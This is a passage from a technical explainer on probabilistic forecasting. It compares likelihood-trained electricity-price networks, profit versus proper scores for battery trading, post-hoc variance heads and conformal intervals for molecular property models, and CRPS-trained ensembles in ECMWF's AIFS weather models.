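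Both exceptions came from TimeXer in Germany, where the MAE rose by 0.9% and the MSE by 5.8%. The MSE gives more weight to large misses, so the network may have fitted some volatile hours poorly. But in a version that kept TimeXer's original settings, such as its learning rate, the MSE in Germany was slightly lower than the baseline's and the MAE was 0.5% higher.

### How much of GCGNet's gain came from the switch

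GCGNet is the closest test of replacing MAE with a likelihood as the training loss. The table compares its MAE before and after the switch with that of the unmodified TimeXer.

| Market | GCGNet before | GCGNet after | Change | TimeXer, unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic | 0.2700 | 0.2525 | −6.5% | 0.2755 |
| PJM | 0.1694 | 0.1618 | −4.5% | 0.1760 |
| Belgium | 0.2673 | 0.2516 | −5.9% | 0.2521 |
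| France | 0.2345 | 0.2006 | −14.5% | 0.1930 |
| Germany | 0.4804 | 0.3981 | −17.1% | 0.4220 |

The gains were largest in France and Germany, where the original GCGNet was furthest behind TimeXer, and Germany accounts for about half of the average improvement. Li and colleagues had found GCGNet at least as accurate as TimeXer on MAE in all five markets, so Cataldo's GCGNet baseline may have been unusually weak. However, the two sets of results aren't directly comparable because Li and colleagues averaged over two forecast lengths.

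Tuning is one possible reason. By default, GCGNet takes the future values of related series, such as wind power and demand, as input. Cataldo withheld them because a real forecaster would not have them. The baseline kept Li and colleagues' settings, which they may have chosen with those values available, while the Halo version's settings were tuned separately.

Cataldo reports results with and without this extra search only for TimeXer, whose average MAE was 0.2591 either way. The search helped in two markets and hurt in three, so a team can probably skip it. But TimeXer's result doesn't show how much of GCGNet's gain came from the search. Replacing the original GCGNet with the unmodified TimeXer would have cut average MAE by 7%, with no change to the loss function.

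Weak tuning is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. The modified GCGNet had the lowest average MAE of any network in the main comparison, 4% below the unmodified TimeXer, and it improved on the unmodified GCGNet in the two markets where that model already beat the unmodified TimeXer.

### What the second output costs

A network can produce the scale through a second output layer, or "head", that uses the same internal features as the first, or through a complete second network that runs alongside it. The second network roughly doubles the number of parameters. On TimeXer, the average MAE was 0.2587 with a second network and 0.2591 with a second head. On CrossLinear, it was 0.2580 with a second network and 0.2618 with a second head. Cataldo recommends the second head unless there is computing power to spare. The experiments ran on one Apple computer with 32 gigabytes of memory.

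Cataldo reports only MAE and MSE, so the coverage of these networks' intervals is unknown. A team could easily check the coverage on held-out prices. For a Laplace distribution, the 80% interval extends 1.61 times the scale on either side of the median.

### Why weighting by noise might help here

Cataldo suggests that electricity prices have changing volatility, which the scale output can learn, and that the data on which Stirn and colleagues found worse central forecasts lacked it. The results with a second network support part of this explanation. That network shares no features with the first, so it can affect the central forecast only by changing how much each example counts in training.

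Suppose the typical miss is €3 in a quiet hour and €15 in a volatile one, and that the scale output has learned this. By the same arithmetic as for the sine wave, a volatile hour has five times the influence of a quiet one under squared error, the same influence under absolute error or the β-NLL with β = 0.5, and one fifth as much under the Laplace NLL. Unlike the large misses on the sine wave, those in volatile hours may be unavoidable. If so, giving them less influence keeps them from distorting what the network learns from quiet hours.

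If this argument is right, a network trained on absolute error should benefit less, because that loss already limits the influence of volatile hours. Suppose a network estimates one quantity from many hours, half of them quiet and half volatile, with Laplace noise. Switching from squared error to the β-NLL lowers the standard error of its estimate by 54%, while switching from absolute error to the Laplace NLL lowers it by only 17%. But Cataldo's largest gain came from GCGNet, the one network trained on absolute error, which is another reason to suspect a weak baseline.

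Other work on electricity prices suggests that a distribution costs little accuracy but does not necessarily improve it. Lipiecki and Weron describe a neural network that returns four parameters of a Johnson's SU distribution for each hour. Its τ-quantile is

ξ + λ sinh((z − γ)/δ),

where z is the τ-quantile of the standard normal distribution. The location ξ and scale λ place and stretch the distribution, while γ and δ control its skewness and the weight of its tails. This lets the network represent a price that might spike upwards but is unlikely to fall as far. According to Lipiecki and Weron, its point forecasts are about as accurate as those of a standard network.

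### What a battery trader needs from a forecast

Researchers often test the financial value of price forecasts by simulating a battery that buys electricity in a cheap hour and sells it in an expensive one. If the battery loses 5% of the energy when charging and another 5% when discharging, it must buy 1.05 MWh to store 1 MWh, and can sell 0.95 MWh. Buying at €40 per MWh and selling at €90 per MWh earns about €43.

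A trader who wants the highest expected profit and will accept whatever price the auction sets needs only the expected price for each hour. The profit is a sale price minus a purchase price, each multiplied by a constant, so expected profit depends only on expected prices. Hirsch and Ziel note that such a trader gains nothing from a probabilistic forecast.

The trader does need mean prices, though, and a model trained on MAE forecasts medians. If the evening price has a median of €90 but occasional spikes raise its mean to €100, using the median understates the expected profit by €9.50.

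The spread and the correlation between hours start to matter when the trader sets price limits or wants to avoid bad days. If the buying and selling prices each have a standard deviation of €20 and are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of €28. With a correlation of 0.8, it is only €13. A network that outputs a separate scale for each hour, as Halo does, doesn't provide that correlation.

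### When an exaggerated spread earns more

One popular test strategy uses quantiles as price limits. The trader uses median forecasts to pick the cheapest and most expensive hours, then offers to buy in the cheapest hour at up to a high quantile of its price and to sell in the most expensive hour at no less than a low quantile of its price. Hirsch and Ziel analyse a version in which either both orders go through or neither does. They prove that a forecaster can sometimes earn more under this strategy by overstating the spread.

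In one of their simulated cases, the two prices average €50 and €100, with a standard deviation of €10. In another, they average €90 and €100, with a standard deviation of €20. The table compares a forecast that uses the true standard deviation with one that doubles it, for a trader whose buying limit is the 0.75 quantile and whose selling limit is the 0.25 quantile. It assumes that prices are normal and independent and that the battery loses no energy.

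| Average prices | Stated spread | Chance of trading | Average profit per trade | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50 and €100 | Correct | 56% | €58.50 | €32.90 |
| €50 and €100 | Doubled | 83% | €53.50 | €44.50 |
| €90 and €100 | Correct | 56% | €26.90 | €15.20 |
| €90 and €100 | Doubled | 83% | €17.00 | €14.20 |

In the first case nearly every trade makes money, so the limits mostly block profitable ones, and a forecast that loosens them earns more. In the second case many of the extra trades lose money. A trader who knew the true distribution could choose better limits in both cases. But in the first case, someone who ranked the two forecasts by profit, with the limits fixed at these quantiles, would pick the one that misstates the distribution.

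### Profit as a score for seven forecasters

Hirsch and Ziel also tested a strategy without fixed limits. The forecaster supplies many scenarios, each covering all 24 prices, and an optimiser finds the trades with the highest average profit across them. For a cautious trader, it can instead maximise the conditional value-at-risk, which at the 90% level is the average profit on the worst 10% of days.

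The comparison used German electricity prices from the end of 2018 to the end of 2023. Two of the seven forecasters were simple baselines. Two more used past errors to build a distribution around a widely used linear point forecast. One resampled the errors, and the other fitted a normal distribution to them. The last three were versions of a model that estimates a separate spread for each hour and day. These three had identical hourly distributions but treated the correlation between hours differently.

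For any set of trades, the scenarios imply a profit level that the actual profit should fall below on only 10% of days. The last column shows how often the actual profit fell below that level, for a battery that takes four hours to charge and completes up to two cycles a day.

| Forecaster | MAE | CRPS | Days below the 10% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random past days | 69.8 | 56.3 | 7% |
| Same day last week, plus past errors | 34.5 | 29.2 | 40% |
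| Linear forecast, plus resampled errors | 16.2 | 13.5 | 32% |
| Linear forecast, plus normal errors | 16.3 | 13.2 | 22% |
| Varying spread, hours independent | 14.7 | 10.8 | 22% |
| Varying spread, hours correlated | 14.7 | 10.8 | 16% |

The seventh forecaster, which used a different set of correlations for each weekday, matched the last row. The models with a varying spread had a 10% lower MAE and a 19% lower CRPS than the linear forecast with normal errors. The larger drop in CRPS suggests that they described both the uncertainty and the central price better, although they also used more elaborate inputs.

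When the trader maximised average profit, the models with the best scores earned the most. When the trader maximised conditional value-at-risk at the 75% or 90% level, the linear forecast with resampled errors earned the most, even though its scores were clearly worse. But on about a third of days, its profits fell below a level they were supposed to fall below on only 10% of days. It drew its errors from the data used to fit the model, and these tend to be smaller than errors on new days.

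A forecaster who understates risk leads a cautious trader to trade more boldly, which earns more on average. Judging forecasters by total profit therefore favors those who expose the trader to more risk than the trader wanted. The Sharpe ratio, which divides average profit by its variability, doesn't solve the problem. The random past days scored surprisingly well on it, probably because such wide scenarios led to very conservative trades.

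Hirsch and Ziel show that profit is not a strictly proper score, even for a trader who cares only about average profit. To schedule a battery that charges in one hour and discharges in another, the trader needs to know only which hours will be cheapest and most expensive. Every forecast that gets those two right yields the same profit, however wrong it is about the other 22. The same forecast could perform badly for a four-hour battery, whose schedule also depends on the next-cheapest hours. Profit can therefore fail to separate good forecasts from bad ones, and a ranking based on one battery may not hold for another.

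Lipiecki and Weron found a similar split between scores and profits. They tested nine versions of pretrained forecasting models and two models built for electricity prices on German, Polish and Spanish data from 2021 to 2025. The TabPFN models, pretrained entirely on synthetic data, had the best scores in all three countries. They also earned the most when the trader set no price limits or took more risk. The network with the Johnson's SU distribution earned more when the trader's risk tolerance was lower. The trading strategy set its limits from quantiles, so Hirsch and Ziel's criticism probably applies here too.

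Hirsch and Ziel recommend using strictly proper scores, profits and a check on the decisions together. For the check, they compare how well all the forecasters predicted the profits from the trades based on each forecaster's scenarios. If a rival predicted those profits significantly better than the forecaster who supplied the scenarios, the trader has reason to distrust the trades.

### Training on the cost of the decision

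If a better score doesn't guarantee a better decision, a modeller can add the decision to the training loss. Raeth and Ludwig (2026), in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, do this for models that express a forecast as a set of samples. Their loss is

(1 − w) × energy score + w × decision loss.

For a single quantity, the energy score is the CRPS. To compute the decision loss, the model draws samples for a past case, and an optimiser finds the action with the lowest average cost across them. The loss is what that action would have cost given the actual outcome. Training then adjusts the samples in the direction that would have led to a cheaper action. Before training, Raeth and Ludwig scale the energy score and the decision loss to similar sizes, so that w is roughly the decision loss's share of the total loss.

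The decision loss is proper because acting on the true distribution gives the lowest expected cost, but it is not strictly proper because many distributions lead to the same action. The energy score makes the combined loss strictly proper as long as w is below 1. In a synthetic test with w = 1, the recommended actions were still sensible, but the forecast distributions degenerated to extreme values.

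One of their tests concerns an offshore wind farm that has to commit to a level of output six hours ahead. The farm earns revenue in proportion to its commitment, a, and pays a penalty if its actual output, P, falls short. Both are shares of full capacity. With the penalty weight at their main setting of 5, the cost is

−a + 5 × max(0, a − P)².

Turbines run at full output in strong wind but shut down for safety above about 22 metres per second. Suppose the chance of a shutdown is p and the farm otherwise runs at full output. The best commitment, as a fraction of capacity, is 1/(10p), up to a maximum of 1. At p = 10% the farm should commit its full capacity, but at 20% it should commit only half. The median forecast is full output in both cases. A farm that followed the median at p = 20% would have an expected net return of zero, compared with 0.25 if it committed half.

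Raeth and Ludwig trained on wind data for 2005 to 2019 and tested on 2021, which included 105 cases near or above the shutdown speed. With w = 0.9, one type of model improved in these cases by 12% on the energy score and 11% on the decision loss. The gap between its predicted and actual costs shrank by 22%. But average cost over all cases stayed about the same, and forecasts became slightly worse at wind speeds where the turbines run at a steady full output. At those speeds, a small change in the forecast wind speed doesn't alter the best commitment, so the decision loss provides no training signal.

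A second type of model already forecast shutdowns well and improved consistently only when the penalty weight was 10. In a frost-protection test for Berlin, decision-aware training made this model's cost predictions up to about 15% more accurate but barely changed the costs themselves. Frost occurred in about a quarter of cases, so ordinary training already included plenty of examples near freezing. On frosty days, the first type of model forecast temperatures that were too low, and the new loss did not correct this.

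In the synthetic test, the reduction in decision costs shrank as the training set grew and disappeared by 12,800 examples. The method is most promising when data are limited and the costly events are rare.

### When the costs change

A decision-aware model contains one decision-maker's costs, so each decision-maker needs a separate model, as Raeth and Ludwig note. Choosing w also requires testing several values, and each training step takes longer because it includes an optimisation.

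The model still produces a full distribution, so a wind farm facing a new penalty can calculate a new commitment immediately, unlike a shop whose model was trained for a single quantile. But training may have distorted that distribution to suit the old penalty. With the penalty weight at 10, the second type of model exaggerated wind speeds near the shutdown threshold to hedge against the penalty. If the penalty later fell, a farm still using those forecasts could commit too little power, and a maintenance crew using them would expect dangerous winds too often. A model trained only on the energy score doesn't have this distortion, and both users could apply their own costs to the same forecast.

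## Molecular properties: keeping the point model and adding uncertainty afterwards

Chemists calculate a molecule's energy from quantum mechanics, usually with an approximation called density functional theory (DFT). A neural network trained on past DFT results can predict the energy of a new molecule with far less computation. QM9, a standard test for such networks, contains about 130,000 small organic molecules with calculated energies and other properties. Researchers usually compare models on it by MAE.

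A chemist can't tell from a good MAE which predictions to check. In *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026) point out that the decisions that follow a prediction are mostly yes-or-no, such as whether to accept a predicted structure or rerun DFT. They tested the AIMNet2 network on 3.76 million molecules outside its training data and used a reliability check to rank its predictions. Errors averaged 0.49 kilocalories per mole on the 100,000 predictions ranked most reliable and 11.3 on the 100,000 ranked least reliable.

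The electricity networks learned to predict the spread of outcomes during training, which also changed their central forecasts. Retraining the largest chemistry models this way takes too much computation. The alternative is to keep the point model unchanged and estimate its errors afterwards.

### Why the stated spread shrinks towards zero

There is also a statistical reason to estimate the spread separately. A large network can fit its training data almost exactly, including the noise. A variance output trained on the same data is then fitted to errors far smaller than those the network will make on new molecules. Jordahn and colleagues call this variance overfitting.

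The variance gradient of the Gaussian NLL shows how this happens. For an error of r, the gradient is (σ² − r²)/(2σ⁴). Once the network fits a training molecule exactly, r is zero and the gradient becomes 1/(2σ²). This is always positive, so every training step lowers the variance. The gradient also grows as the variance shrinks, from 0.5 at a variance of 1 to 50 at a variance of 0.01.

Suppose a network fits its training energies to within 0.5 units but is typically off by 5 units on new ones. If it predicts a standard deviation of 0.5 for the new energies, a typical error is ten standard deviations, which adds 50 to the NLL.

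The simplest repair is to multiply all the stated variances by one factor. Schäfer, Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble*, give the factor that minimises the Gaussian NLL on hold-out data:

factor = average of (error² / stated variance).

If this average is 100, the stated standard deviations are ten times too small.

On QM9, ordinary NLL training gave an average test NLL of 28.5 for U0, a molecule's internal energy at absolute zero. Rescaling on hold-out data lowered it to −2.93, which implies that the stated standard deviations had been about eight times too small. For the energy of the highest occupied electron orbital, the NLL fell from 281 to −1.94, which implies a factor of about 24. β-NLL and the faithful method, which protect the central forecast, did not prevent this underestimation.

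The collapse was much milder on two tabular datasets, California housing and song release years. Jordahn and colleagues suggest that training on these stopped before the networks could fit every example.

### A spread for a frozen model

Rescaling corrects the average size of the spread but not how the spread differs between molecules. Jordahn and colleagues therefore learn the whole variance function from hold-out data. They first train an ordinary point model and freeze it. Then they run the hold-out molecules through it and save the features each layer computes for each atom.

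For each layer, they fit a small "variance head" that predicts

σ² = sum over atoms of log(1 + exp(w · z)).

Here z is the list of features for one atom at that layer, and w is a list of weights, the only part that training adjusts. The logarithm and exponential keep each atom's contribution positive. The heads are trained with the Gaussian NLL, using the point model's errors on molecules outside its training set.

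The QM9 network supplies five layers of features and therefore five variances. The final forecast is an equal mixture of five normal distributions, all centred on the original point forecast. Its variance is the average of the five, and its tails are heavier than those of a single normal distribution.

The earlier layers matter because the last one is tuned to predict the central value. For U0, a head on the last layer alone had an average NLL of −0.84, while the best single layer, in the middle of the network, had −3.37 and the mixture had −3.46. On ten of the 13 prediction tasks that Jordahn and colleagues studied, the last layer still contained the relevant information, but a small neural network could recover it only with careful tuning.

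The method resembles the middle phase of Nix and Weigend's 1994 procedure, which also used separate data, but omits the final joint training.

The same heads would work on a point model trained on MAE. With the Gaussian NLL, they would learn the average squared error around the model's median forecast. If the team used the Laplace NLL instead, the heads would learn a Laplace scale.

### Results on QM9

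Jordahn and colleagues trained on 110,000 molecules, held out 10,000 and tested on 10,381. The table gives averages over three training runs. The NLLs are calculated after rescaling on the held-out molecules, except in the last column, where the heads needed no rescaling. Energy MAEs are in thousandths of an electronvolt.

| Property | MAE, point model kept | MAE, ordinary NLL training | NLL, point model with one constant spread | NLL, ordinary NLL training | NLL, heads added afterwards |
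|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal energy, U0 | 5.64 | 5.89 | −2.85 | −2.93 | −3.46 |
| Free energy, G | 7.21 | 7.55 | −2.74 | −2.84 | −3.16 |
| Highest occupied orbital | 26.6 | 25.4 | −1.69 | −1.94 | −1.96 |
| Gap between orbitals | 43.4 | 43.6 | −1.29 | −1.42 | −1.48 |
| Polarisability, α | 0.077 | 0.044 | −0.41 | −1.36 | −1.04 |

For U0, keeping the point model avoided a 4% rise in MAE and lowered the NLL by 0.53, which means that the forecasts typically gave the true energy a probability density 1.7 times as high. Jordahn and colleagues also found that on U0, G and two related energies, only the heads produced a calibrated spread that varied usefully between molecules. The networks trained on a likelihood gave almost the same spread for every molecule.

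Polarisability, which measures how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's electrons, is the counterexample. Ordinary NLL training gave a 43% lower MAE and a better NLL than the point model. But the point model's MAE of 0.077 has a standard error of 0.026, which is consistent with two runs near 0.05 and one failed run near 0.13. The faithful method, whose central forecasts should be about as good as the point model's, had an MAE of 0.050.

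NLL training was 12% more accurate even against 0.050, so the failed run explains most, but not all, of the gap. The gain for the highest occupied orbital was similar but smaller. Heads added afterwards can't produce such gains or repair a point model that trained badly.

The heads need little hold-out data. With only 200 hold-out molecules, about 0.2% of the number used for training, they beat every jointly trained network on another of the energies.

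### Models too large to retrain

Jordahn and colleagues then tried the method on UMA and AllScAIP, two chemistry models trained on 100 million molecules. Retraining either model with a variance output was infeasible, so they compared the heads only with a constant spread. They fitted the heads on 10,000 molecules, tested them on another 10,000, and repeated this on three separate samples.

Compared with a constant spread, the heads lowered the average NLL from 0.29 to −1.36 for UMA and from −0.35 to −1.94 for AllScAIP without changing the central forecasts. The density at the true energy was typically about five times as high. When Jordahn and colleagues removed the predictions with the widest spread first, the MAE of the rest fell almost as fast as when they removed those with the largest actual errors first. A chemist with time to check only some of the predictions could therefore start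 with those that have the widest spread.

Running the molecules through each model took about 12 hours per sample on a graphics processor (GPU), and fitting the heads took about one hour on an ordinary processor.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

A chemist who wants only an interval doesn't need variance heads. Conformal prediction builds one from any point model's hold-out errors, much as a shop can set its safety margin from past forecast errors. Suppose a chemist has nine hold-out molecules and wants 80% intervals.

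1. Predict each hold-out molecule and record the size of the miss. In order, the nine misses are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 11 and 20.
2. Add one to the number of misses and multiply by the desired coverage, rounding up if necessary. Here 10 × 0.8 = 8.
3. Take the miss with that rank. The eighth smallest is 11.
4. Give every new forecast an interval of plus or minus 11. A forecast of 250 becomes 239 to 261.

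The method works because the new molecule's miss is equally likely to take any of the ten places when ranked with the other nine. It is 11 or less if it ranks among the eight smallest, which happens with probability 8/10. *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* (Dheur and Ben Taieb, 2023) gives the general guarantee. With n hold-out cases and a desired coverage of c, the probability of coverage is (n + 1)c, rounded up to a whole number and then divided by n + 1.

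The guarantee requires the hold-out and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from the same population are exchangeable, but cases are not if the kind of molecule changes between calibration and use. The errors need not be normal and the model need not be good, although a poor model gives wide intervals.

The stated probability is an average over possible hold-out sets as well as new molecules. The actual coverage of a particular margin typically differs from 80% by about 12 percentage points with nine hold-out molecules, and by about one point with 1,000. A 95% interval needs at least 19 hold-out molecules, because with nine, step 2 would require the tenth smallest of nine misses.

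### Intervals that vary in width

This version gives every molecule an interval of the same width because step 4 attaches the same margin to every forecast. Suppose half of the molecules have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 and the other half have a standard deviation of 10. The 90% margin is then 12.8, which covers practically all of the easy molecules but only 80% of the hard ones. Coverage is 90% on average but wrong for both groups. To cover 90% of each group, the margins would have to be 3.3 for the easy molecules and 16.4 for the hard ones.

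If the model also predicts a spread for each molecule, the chemist can divide each hold-out error by that molecule's spread before ranking. The value taken from the ranking is then a multiplier for the spread. With a multiplier of 1.8, a molecule with a predicted spread of 3 gets a margin of 5.4, and one with a spread of 10 gets 18. The average guarantee still holds even if the predicted spreads are poor.

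Jordahn and colleagues tested both versions on their 13 tasks. At a target of 90%, the constant-width intervals covered 89.9% of outcomes and the adaptive ones 89.7%. The median adaptive interval was 14% narrower, but the mean was 11% wider, because a few molecules received very wide intervals.

Intervals taken directly from the mixture of variance heads have no coverage guarantee. At the same target, they covered 94.3% of the true values and were on average 40% wider than the constant-width intervals. At equal coverage, their median width would have been 11% smaller than the constant width, and their mean width about 1% smaller. A chemist can also apply the conformal step to these heads, which keeps the varying widths and adds the coverage guarantee.

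### What recalibration does to sharpness

Quantile recalibration corrects a whole forecast distribution, whereas conformal prediction corrects one interval at a time. It replaces each stated probability with the frequency observed on hold-out data. Suppose a model's errors are normal but its stated standard deviation is half the true one, so that only 74% of outcomes fall below its stated 0.9 quantile. Recalibration relabels that value as the 0.74 quantile and moves the 0.9 quantile twice as far from the centre.

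The corrected forecast is less sharp because the original intervals were too narrow. If a model's intervals are too wide, the same procedure narrows them. Dheur and Ben Taieb proved that one version of quantile recalibration is a special case of conformal prediction, so it has the same guarantee.

A 2023 study, then the largest on calibration in neural networks that predict quantities, used 57 tabular datasets. Networks that forecast a mixture of three normal distributions and were trained on negative log-likelihood (NLL) were significantly miscalibrated on 11 of the 57. For every type of network, correcting the forecasts after training gave better calibration than adding a penalty for miscalibration to the training loss.

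Correcting forecasts after training improved calibration more than training with a penalty did, but it gave a higher (worse) CRPS, except in networks that forecast quantiles directly. Stronger penalties improved calibration but worsened the CRPS and widened the forecasts, so Dheur and Ben Taieb accepted only penalties that raised the CRPS by at most 10% on validation data. They recommend correction after training when calibration is critical, and a penalty when the CRPS also matters.

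Correcting the forecasts by joining the observed frequencies with straight lines significantly worsened the NLL, because it creates abrupt jumps in the density, while using a smooth curve did little harm. *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression* (Dheur and Ben Taieb, 2024), a follow-up on the same datasets, applied the correction at every training step and once more on hold-out data at the end. This improved the NLL on most datasets while keeping the forecasts calibrated, but each training step took nearly twice as long.

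### When the new cases differ from the old

Chemists often want predictions for new kinds of molecules, which breaks the assumption of exchangeability. In *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, Srivastava and Kassetty (2026) measured the effect on predictions of lipophilicity, a compound's tendency to dissolve in fat rather than water. They trained a tree-based model and tested it on molecules whose scaffolds, or core ring structures, were not in the training data.

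The 90% intervals calibrated on molecules with familiar scaffolds covered only 84.1% of test molecules with unseen scaffolds. With the same model and test molecules, calibrating on other molecules with unseen scaffolds raised coverage to 90.4% and made the intervals 15% wider. This required laboratory measurements for 428 such molecules, which a chemist starting on a new family of compounds may not have. In a second task, predicting whether a compound enters the brain, coverage stayed above 90% with either calibration set, so unseen scaffolds do not always cause a shortfall.

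The loss can be much larger. *SteelAgent* (2026) reports 90% intervals for the strength of steel whose coverage ranged from 91.0% down to 37.6%. Coverage was lowest when the test data came from a source absent from training. Average widths stayed between 357 and 412 megapascals, so they were little indication that the errors had grown.

If a chemist knows roughly how the new molecules differ from the hold-out set, giving more weight to the errors on hold-out molecules that resemble them can help. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) used this approach when the mix of property values had changed. The weighting gave more reliable coverage on solubility data without retraining the model.

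Training on a likelihood may also help under drift, though the evidence is thin. In *Noise Titration*, Wang (2026) simulated a series that reverts to an average level and whose parameters drift over time. EnbPI, a conformal-type method designed for time series, produced 90% intervals that covered 67.5% of outcomes. Fern, a network trained on the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, covered 85.3%.

The comparison covers one simulated process, Fern is Wang's own model, and EnbPI used only five resampled versions of the data. On two other simulated systems, Fern's 90% intervals covered only 33% to 60% of outcomes when Wang added heavy noise. Both approaches still require continued coverage checks as new outcomes arrive.

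Variance heads have the same weakness, because they learn only from errors on familiar molecules. Jordahn and colleagues tested whether the predicted spread was wider for molecules from another dataset than for those in QM9. For U0, the outside molecule had the wider spread in 71% of random pairs when the model used variance heads, compared with 91% after ordinary NLL training. Across the ten QM9 properties, the heads did better than NLL training on five and worse on five.

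In a similar test, Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, fitted small uncertainty models to frozen chemistry networks and applied them to molecules sticking to surfaces. The rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error reached 0.76 on some datasets. On others it was negative, so predictions with lower stated uncertainty tended to have larger errors. Calibration was poor on all the datasets. Additional training on examples from the hardest datasets made the correlations positive.

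### The cost of an ensemble

The usual way to estimate this kind of uncertainty is with an ensemble of separately trained networks. *BLIPs* (2025) proposes an alternative that needs less computation, but reports that ensembles remain among the most effective methods for both accuracy and uncertainty. Ensembles require extra computation for every prediction as well as for training.

One training run on QM9 takes about 16 GPU hours per property, so an ensemble of five takes about 80. Adding variance heads to a single run takes about one more hour on an ordinary processor.

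The computing time per prediction matters even more in simulations of moving atoms, where one nanosecond can require a million predictions. With five networks, the same total computing time allows a simulation only a fifth as long. Averages calculated from it would have random errors about 2.2 times as large, which could outweigh the benefit of knowing how uncertain the predictions are.

Schäfer and colleagues reduce the computation with a shallow ensemble, whose members share every layer except the last. This saves the most computation for energies. Simulations also need the forces on the atoms, and estimating the uncertainty of those forces requires a separate calculation for each member.

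| Method | Training cost | Cost of each energy prediction | Effect on the central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of N networks | N full runs | N times | Replaces it with an average |
| Shallow ensemble | About one run, or N times as much if it includes force uncertainty | About the same | May change it |
| Variance heads on a frozen model | About one processor hour on top of the existing model | About the same | None |
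| Constant-width conformal intervals | Predictions for the hold-out data | The same | None |

Schäfer and colleagues found that shallow ensembles trained only on the likelihood of energies gave poorly calibrated force uncertainties. They corrected this by training first on energies and adding the force likelihood in a short final stage, which took up to 96% less time than using the force likelihood throughout.

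A full ensemble is not always worth the extra computation. Mehdi and colleagues trained four copies of AIMNet2 and found only a weak rank correlation, 0.23, between the copies' disagreement and the actual error. Networks trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so they can agree on a wrong prediction.

They also built a small classifier that reads the features of a single frozen network and estimates the chance that the network's error exceeds 1.64 kilocalories per mole. It classified 71.6% of the test molecules correctly and added less than 1% to the computation. Classifying molecules by whether the ensemble's disagreement was above or below its median was correct for 57.6% of them, while calling every prediction reliable would have been correct for 60%.

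This comparison is somewhat unfair to the ensemble. The median split labelled half of the predictions unreliable when only 40% were, and a random split in half would have scored 50%. The classifier had also been trained on this exact question. Still, the comparison shows that a check designed for the chemist's decision can work better than a general one that takes more computation.

### Checking a prediction is not the same as choosing a molecule

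A wide interval is a good reason to check a prediction, but not necessarily to reject the molecule. Srivastava and Kassetty simulated a laboratory that could test 15% of the candidates and wanted those with high lipophilicity. When it picked the molecules with the highest point forecasts, 61.5% were hits. When it first discarded the 20% with the widest intervals, the share of hits fell to 59.1%.

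The conformal step did not change this result. It adds the same amount to both ends of every interval, so the same molecules have the widest intervals before and after calibration.

Filtering out molecules with wide uncertainty can discard the better candidate. Suppose a hit needs a value of at least 3. One molecule has a forecast of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a forecast of 3.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If errors are normal, their chances of being hits are 69% and 58%, but the filter might discard the first because its standard deviation is larger. A laboratory with a calibrated distribution for each molecule can instead rank the candidates by their chance of reaching the threshold.

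## Weather forecasting: from one forecast to fifty-one

Unlike a chemistry model, which predicts one molecule at a time, a weather model predicts temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at hundreds of thousands of places at once, so its forecast is a set of maps. Training the model to give a single answer hides the uncertainty, as in the other cases, and also changes how the maps look.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries, now runs both point and probabilistic forecasting models. Its physics-based system, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), produces an ensemble, a set of forecasts started from slightly different conditions. At the end of February 2025, ECMWF added a machine-learned model, AIFS Single, which produces one forecast at a time. ECMWF trained it on squared error, so its forecasts tend toward the mean of the possible outcomes.

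On 1 July 2025 ECMWF (2025) announced AIFS ENS, an ensemble version that produces 51 forecasts. It was ECMWF's first operational machine-learned model to use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) as its training loss. Version 2 of both models followed on 12 May 2026.

### Why a storm in the wrong place counts twice

Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of four towns, each equally likely to be hit, and leave the other three dry. This table compares three single forecasts, with errors added up over the towns.

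| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mm in one town, none elsewhere | 600 | 30 |
| 5 mm in all four towns | 300 | 30 |
| No rain anywhere | 400 | 20 |

Only the first forecast describes weather that could happen. But three times out of four it predicts rain in a dry town and misses the rain in the wet one, so it is penalised for two errors, which meteorologists call the double penalty. Predicting the mean, 5 mm everywhere, minimises squared error. Predicting no rain minimises absolute error because the median in each town is zero, so a model trained on MAE would not predict the storm.

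A storm's position becomes less certain further ahead, so a model trained on squared error produces smoother maps for later days. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) shows this by comparing one-day and ten-day wind forecasts from a version of AIFS trained this way.

The blurring comes mainly from the loss function, not the network's design. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, ran ten AI weather models with very different designs and found that all those trained on squared error lost fine detail. They also cite an experiment in which changing only the loss function of GraphCast, a single-forecast model, reduced the size of the smallest features it represented realistically from 1,250 km to 160 km.

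A sharper map can be less accurate. In the example, the sharp forecast has twice the expected squared error of the blurred one, and the blurred one gives the right total for the four towns, 20 mm. But the blurred map is no help to people who need to know about heavy rain. If drains overflow at 15 mm, a forecast of 5 mm everywhere gives no warning, even though one town will certainly flood.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

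An ensemble can show the storm at full intensity without placing it in only one town. Suppose an ensemble has four forecasts, called members, and each puts the storm in a different town. Each town then gets 20 mm in one of the four members, which correctly implies a 25% chance.

For an ensemble, the CRPS is the average absolute error of the members minus half the average distance between them. With members x₁ to x_M and outcome y,

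CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xⱼ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σ Σ |xⱼ − xₖ|.

In the town that gets the rain, the members' average error is 15 mm and half their average distance from each other is 3.75 mm, so the CRPS is 15 − 3.75 = 11.25 mm. In each dry town, the average error is 5 mm, so the CRPS is 5 − 3.75 = 1.25 mm. The total is 15 mm, compared with 20 mm for the best single forecast in the table. If all four members forecast the same blurred 5 mm, the total would be 30 mm.

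### Two members and the "almost fair" correction

Training takes more computing power with each extra member, so ECMWF trained the operational AIFS ENS with only two members at a time. Using so few members distorts the score.

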